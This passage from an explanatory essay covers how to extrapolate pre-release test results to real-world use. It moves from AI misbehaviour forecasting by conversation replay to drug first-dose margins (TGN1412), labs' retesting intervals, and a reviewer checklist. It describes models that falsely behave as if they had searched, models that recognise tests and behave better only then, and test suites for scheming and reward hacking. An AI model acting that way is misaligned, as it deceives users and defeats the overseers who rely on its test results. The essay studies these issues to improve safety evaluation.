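The overall failure rate in the tests is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. In use it will be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%, more than three times as high, although the model's failure rate on each kind of task stays the same.

To use the formula, the developer has to measure each group's share of use and its failure rate, even for groups that are rare in the tests. The failure rate within each group must also be the same in the tests as in use. If users' coding tasks are longer than the testers' and longer tasks fail more often, 2% is too low, and the developer has to split coding tasks by length and measure again. Khosrowi's correction for worse teachers depends on the same condition.

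The share of each kind of task can change too. Users may give a more capable model harder tasks, so the mix of tasks measured before its release may be out of date within weeks.

Reweighting can make a correct forecast wrong. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case where two populations have the same ages but differ in how some other characteristic depends on age. Similarly, suppose the software that sorts conversations starts filing more of them under "coding", although users ask the same things as before. The share of coding would appear to rise, and reweighting by it would wrongly raise the predicted failure rate. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore start from a diagram of the causes, which has to come from knowledge of the subject. They mark where the populations differ and derive from the diagram which quantities to reweight.

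### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use can avoid much of this by testing on real queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts each kind of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real use.

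The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and a revised set in April, before they looked at the outcomes. They mainly report the revised set, so the test was blind but not strictly a prediction made before release.

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half in 13 cases. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were right about the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for forecasts from OpenAI's usual test, which was made of prompts that had caused trouble before.

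The forecasts were less impressive at predicting how common each kind of misbehaviour would be. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all three releases, but much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts and the previous model's rates each correlate with the actual rates at about 0.87. On the measure that Williams and colleagues registered in advance, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed a lot.

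The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in the mix of queries. Most of the largest errors remained, so the artificial setting had caused them. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replayed replies came from a slightly different software pipeline than the one real users get, and they have since fixed the difference.

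The accuracy of the predictions still depends on the mix of conversations. Replacing recent conversations with WildChat, a dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That larger error is still encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's data, although WildChat might give worse predictions for other companies' models because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

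Replaying can still miss rare failures. As Williams and colleagues note, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Their check of about 700,000 real conversations could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations, assuming the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

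### When the system responds to being tested

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would on the same input in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption. Their software detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only then, so the cars emitted far more on the road. More laboratory tests would have made the estimate of laboratory emissions more precise without revealing the higher emissions on the road.

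Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

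| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

Scheming here means pursuing hidden aims, and reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating. The first column shows only that the copy could identify a test when asked. The copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The second column counts recognition only when the model writes it down.

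Evaluation awareness breaks the transport formula's assumption that P(y | do(x), z) is the same in tests and in use, because being in a test directly affects the outcome. Reweighting z cannot remove that effect, so a developer can match the users' mix of topics, languages and task lengths perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

The developer can't work out the error in the test results from the rate of awareness alone, because the error also depends on how much awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave on 4% of tasks in use, recognises a quarter of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then 3%, a modest error. If it recognises every test and behaves perfectly, the measured rate is 0%, and after 3,000 clean tests the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%. If it recognises every test but behaves no differently, the tests are accurate.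 Automated monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions much more in the tests for scheming than in real conversations, but this judgement is an interpretation of the model's written reasoning. A more direct check is to give the model the same tasks with and without the cues that it is being tested, and compare how often it misbehaves.

Replayed conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures because they consist mostly of real text. A close match is harder to achieve when the model acts as an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses.

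They tested this on records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asking which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. However, they had improved the simulator over several rounds using GPT-5.4 as the judge. The model under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice cues that GPT-5.4 missed.

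## Deciding how far to rely on the prediction and when to measure again

An average error of a factor of 1.75, as in OpenAI's replayed conversations, is acceptable for some uses of the forecasts but not others. A team choosing which misbehaviour to fix first only needs a ranking, and rates that differ tenfold will usually keep their order. A team budgeting for staff to review flagged conversations can tolerate this error if it can hire more people later. A claim that a behaviour is too rare to matter requires an upper limit on its rate. The average error doesn't provide one, because a single forecast can miss by far more, as the one for calculator hacking did.

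### When one direction costs more

Suppose a developer forecasts that a training run will take 100 days and has to reserve computers in advance. Each spare day wastes some money, and each missing day costs four times as much, because the developer has to rent computers at short notice. Let q be the chance that the reservation is long enough. Adding a day wastes 1 unit with probability q and saves 4 units with probability 1 − q, so the developer should stop adding days when q = 4(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. In general,

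q = cost of a missing day / (cost of a missing day + cost of a spare day).

The table gives the best reservation under two assumptions about the forecast's error. The first is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 days. The second is a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 days, which has a similar middle but heavier tails.

| Cost of a missing day, in spare days | q | Days, bell curve | Days, heavier tails |
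|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 80% | 108 | 110 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 131 | 202 |

The choice of error curve hardly matters for an ordinary budget. A safety claim is like the last row, where the answer depends almost entirely on large errors that the forecaster has rarely or never seen, so people who make safety claims often use a conventional margin instead of calculating one.

### The first dose in a human

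Drug developers use such a margin when they first give a new drug to a person. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2005 guidance describes the usual calculation.

1. Find the highest dose that caused no harm in each animal species tested.
2. Convert it to a human equivalent. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram, and the tolerated dose falls roughly with the cube root of body weight. A 60 kg person weighs 240 times as much as a 250 g rat, and the cube root of 240 is 6.2, so toxicologists divide a rat dose by 6.2. They divide a dog dose by 1.8 and a monkey dose by 3.1.
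3. Take the lowest result, unless there is a reason to think another species is a better guide.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally 10.

If a hypothetical drug is harmless to rats at 60 mg/kg and to dogs at 9 mg/kg, the equivalent human doses are 9.7 and 5.0 mg/kg. The first volunteer should get at most 0.5 mg/kg.

The factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals. The guidance recommends a larger one in some cases, such as when harm would be irreversible or the drug acts on a new kind of target.

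### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which help direct the immune system. T cells normally also need a separate signal to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without that signal.

Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg. Dividing that by 3.1 and then by 10 gives a first human dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, about 1/16 of that calculated dose and 1/500 of the monkey dose.

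On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so they could not see how the first man reacted before they treated the last. Within 90 minutes, all six men who received the drug were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, proteins immune cells use as signals, and their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

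TeGenero had reason to think monkeys were a good guide, because the part of CD28 that the drug binds to looked the same in monkeys and humans. In 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control published an explanation of why the monkeys reacted differently. Effector memory cells are T cells that have met an infection before and can release cytokines quickly. The CD4+ type carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, so in the monkeys the drug had nothing to bind to on the cells that probably did most of the damage in humans. Comparative process tracing would have found this difference only if someone had compared the types of cell as well as the molecule.

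A safety factor allows for a difference in size, such as people being five times as sensitive as monkeys to the same effect, but not for a difference in mechanism. The monkeys lacked the mechanism by which TGN1412 harmed people, so their safe dose couldn't be used to estimate what dose would harm people that way. A large enough margin would still have protected the volunteers, and a later trial in Russia started at a thousandth of the London dose without causing such a reaction. But TeGenero couldn't have worked out from the monkey data that it should divide by 500,000 instead of 500.

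In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued new guidance for high-risk drugs, asking developers to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, using all available evidence, including tests on human cells. If this dose differs from the traditional one, the developer starts from the lower dose. The agency also recommended leaving time between dosing one volunteer and the next.

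For an antibody, one way to estimate the lowest active dose is to calculate how much of the target it occupies:

occupied share = D / (D + K),

where D is the dose and K the dose that would occupy half the target. Later calculations put the share for TGN1412 at about 90% at the London dose. That makes K one ninth of 0.1 mg/kg. A share of 10% would take one ninth of K, or about 0.0012 mg/kg, which is 81 times lower than the dose the men received.

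A measurement closer to the target is better only if it includes the process that matters. Human cells in a dish are also a proxy. They reacted little to the antibody TGN1412 when it was dissolved, and researchers got a strong response only after they fixed it to a surface.

### When AI developers test again

AI developers have to choose a margin repeatedly because they keep improving a model after testing it. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them, so developers have to test often enough to notice when a model is approaching one of these thresholds.

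The early frameworks set numerical intervals for repeating tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts that Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including partway through training, and every three months to catch other improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and announced that it would test its frontier models at every twofold rise during training.

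*Effective compute* uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, compute and better algorithms into one number. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds a method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. As a safety buffer, Google DeepMind planned to design its tests so that a model would trigger them while it was still a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the dangerous level.

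By 2026 most of these numbers had gone from the main rules.

| Developer | Early rule | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4 times in effective compute, and every 3 months | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis of any model that is significantly more capable or riskier |
| Google DeepMind | Every 6 times, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after a material gain in capability |
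| OpenAI | Every 2 times during training | Before deployment and during development, with a safety review between stages |

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), frequent testing left teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped a sixfold buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and argues that it should have promised one at least every six months.

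An Anthropic employee replied in the comments to a related criticism that the company's tests might not bring out a model's full abilities. He conceded that the tests had fallen well short of doing so, but argued that this didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds. That defence is reasonable while the distance is large, but it gets weaker with every new model.

Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July has no compute trigger. A report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest report can therefore be seven months out of date. The extra analyses reduce this problem, but Anthropic decides which models are "significantly more capable".

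Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still uses a buffer but doesn't put a number on it. The company sets "alert thresholds" that it expects a model to cross before becoming dangerous, and may test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. The company doesn't explain in its list of past changes why it dropped the fixed intervals.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company needed automated tests that could keep up with its models, because advances in reasoning let it improve them more often and with less training. Occasional deeper tests would check the automated ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before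 a model can move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

Tying tests to releases and stages makes sense because that is when the model reaches more people or systems. Dropping a number that nobody could justify is also honest. But outsiders can tell more easily that a company has missed a six-month deadline than that it has misjudged a "material" gain.

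### Choosing an interval

A developer can calculate how large a buffer it needs from the rate of improvement. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert level the day after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, T months later, and then needs r months to analyse the results and put safeguards in place. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, the alert has to come when the threshold is still at least a factor of

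b = g^((T + r)/12)

away. Anthropic illustrates a year of progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, or 9 times in all. If progress doubled in speed, a year would bring two such years' growth, or 81 times. The table assumes that a response takes four months.

| Months between tests | Buffer at 9 times a year | Buffer at 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |
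| 3 | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 6 | 6.2 times | 39 times |

A developer with a sixfold buffer could test about every six months at the slower rate but would have to test every month at the faster rate. Doubling the rate shortens the interval by more than half because the response still takes four months.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why response time matters. In its 2025 framework, the company had not yet specified what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, and it promised to halt further development until it had. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that it was. A developer can respond within two weeks only if its safeguards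 are nearly ready.

The formula doesn't account for improvements made after training. If a new tool or better prompting improves a model as much as tripling its effective compute would, a sixfold buffer immediately shrinks to twofold. At a growth rate of 9 times a year, the developer then has 3.8 months left, which is less time than the response takes. The early frameworks included time limits partly for this reason.

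It also assumes that danger increases smoothly with effective compute. Scores on some benchmarks can jump, so a model may cross both the alert level and the threshold between two tests. Effective compute is itself a proxy based on scaling laws, and doesn't directly measure the ability to build a weapon or break into a network. Like the safety factor for drugs, a buffer allows for errors in estimating how far away the threshold is, but it doesn't help if a model reaches the dangerous ability by a route that the tests don't measure.

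### Assumptions to state and watch

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. It lists seven such assumptions for future models. One is that the test tasks measure the *precursor capabilities*, the weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. The table gives the other six, each with something a reviewer could monitor.

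| Assumption | What to monitor |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every way the next models could cause harm | Incidents and misuse of kinds that are not on the developer's list |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without its precursor | Any model that does part of the dangerous task but fails the precursor tests |
| Testers bring out the model's full ability | Higher scores that users or other teams later get from the same model |
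| The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | The largest jump in score between consecutive tests |
| The developer tracks everything that improves models | Gains that recorded changes in compute, data, algorithms and tools don't explain |
| Forecasts of ability are accurate | Forecasts registered in advance, compared with the results |

The researchers in the TGN1412 trial assumed that harm would appear in monkeys before it appeared in humans. This assumption failed, and it is similar to the second one in the table.

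Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify several of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own. In 2024 they pointed out that such forecasts had no track record. The forecasts OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4 are a start, but they concern how often a model misbehaves, while these assumptions are about what it will be able to do.

Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say that nobody can show this for some of the assumptions, so their rule would stop such development now. Whether that is right depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay, as in the last row of the reservation table. Someone who rejects the halt still has good reason to want the assumptions listed, because an unwritten assumption is hard to monitor.

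### A procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a prediction can work through these steps.

1. Write down the decision that depends on it, the error the decision can tolerate and the direction in which an error costs more.
2. Name every gap it crosses (range, system or outcome) and the extrapolation distance.
3. Ask which fact justifies each jump and how anyone checked it in the target. A safety factor is not such a fact.
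4. Look at the measurements at both ends of the range, and at whether the smallest cases got as much care as the largest.
5. Compare the forecasts from all plausible curves with the tolerated error, especially on the costly side.
6. Compare the distance covered by the best held-out test with the distance of the prediction.
7. Find out whether anyone has optimised the proxy, and whether the system can recognise a test.
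8. Choose one of the four verdicts below.

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The plausible curves stay within the tolerated error, someone has checked the justifying facts, and a blind test covered a similar distance | The loss of a model several times larger, with thorough tuning and the same training text |
| Accept within limits | These conditions hold only up to a known distance, for certain groups or until a certain date | A mercury thermometer, down to −39 °C |
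| Ask for a measurement nearer the target | The curves or possible mechanisms disagree by more than the tolerated error, and a safe, affordable measurement could separate them | TGN1412, with tests on human cells and then a far smaller dose in one volunteer |
| Reject | Nobody can name a justifying fact, or the evidence contradicts it, and no such measurement is available | A claim that a model is harmless, based only on tests it recognises |

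A reviewer who accepts a prediction should also record when the acceptance expires. For an AI model, it could expire after six months or a threefold rise in effective compute, whichever comes first, or immediately if the developer adds new tools or changes the training method. The reviewer then starts again from the third step, because the fact that justified extrapolating beyond the measured range may no longer hold.
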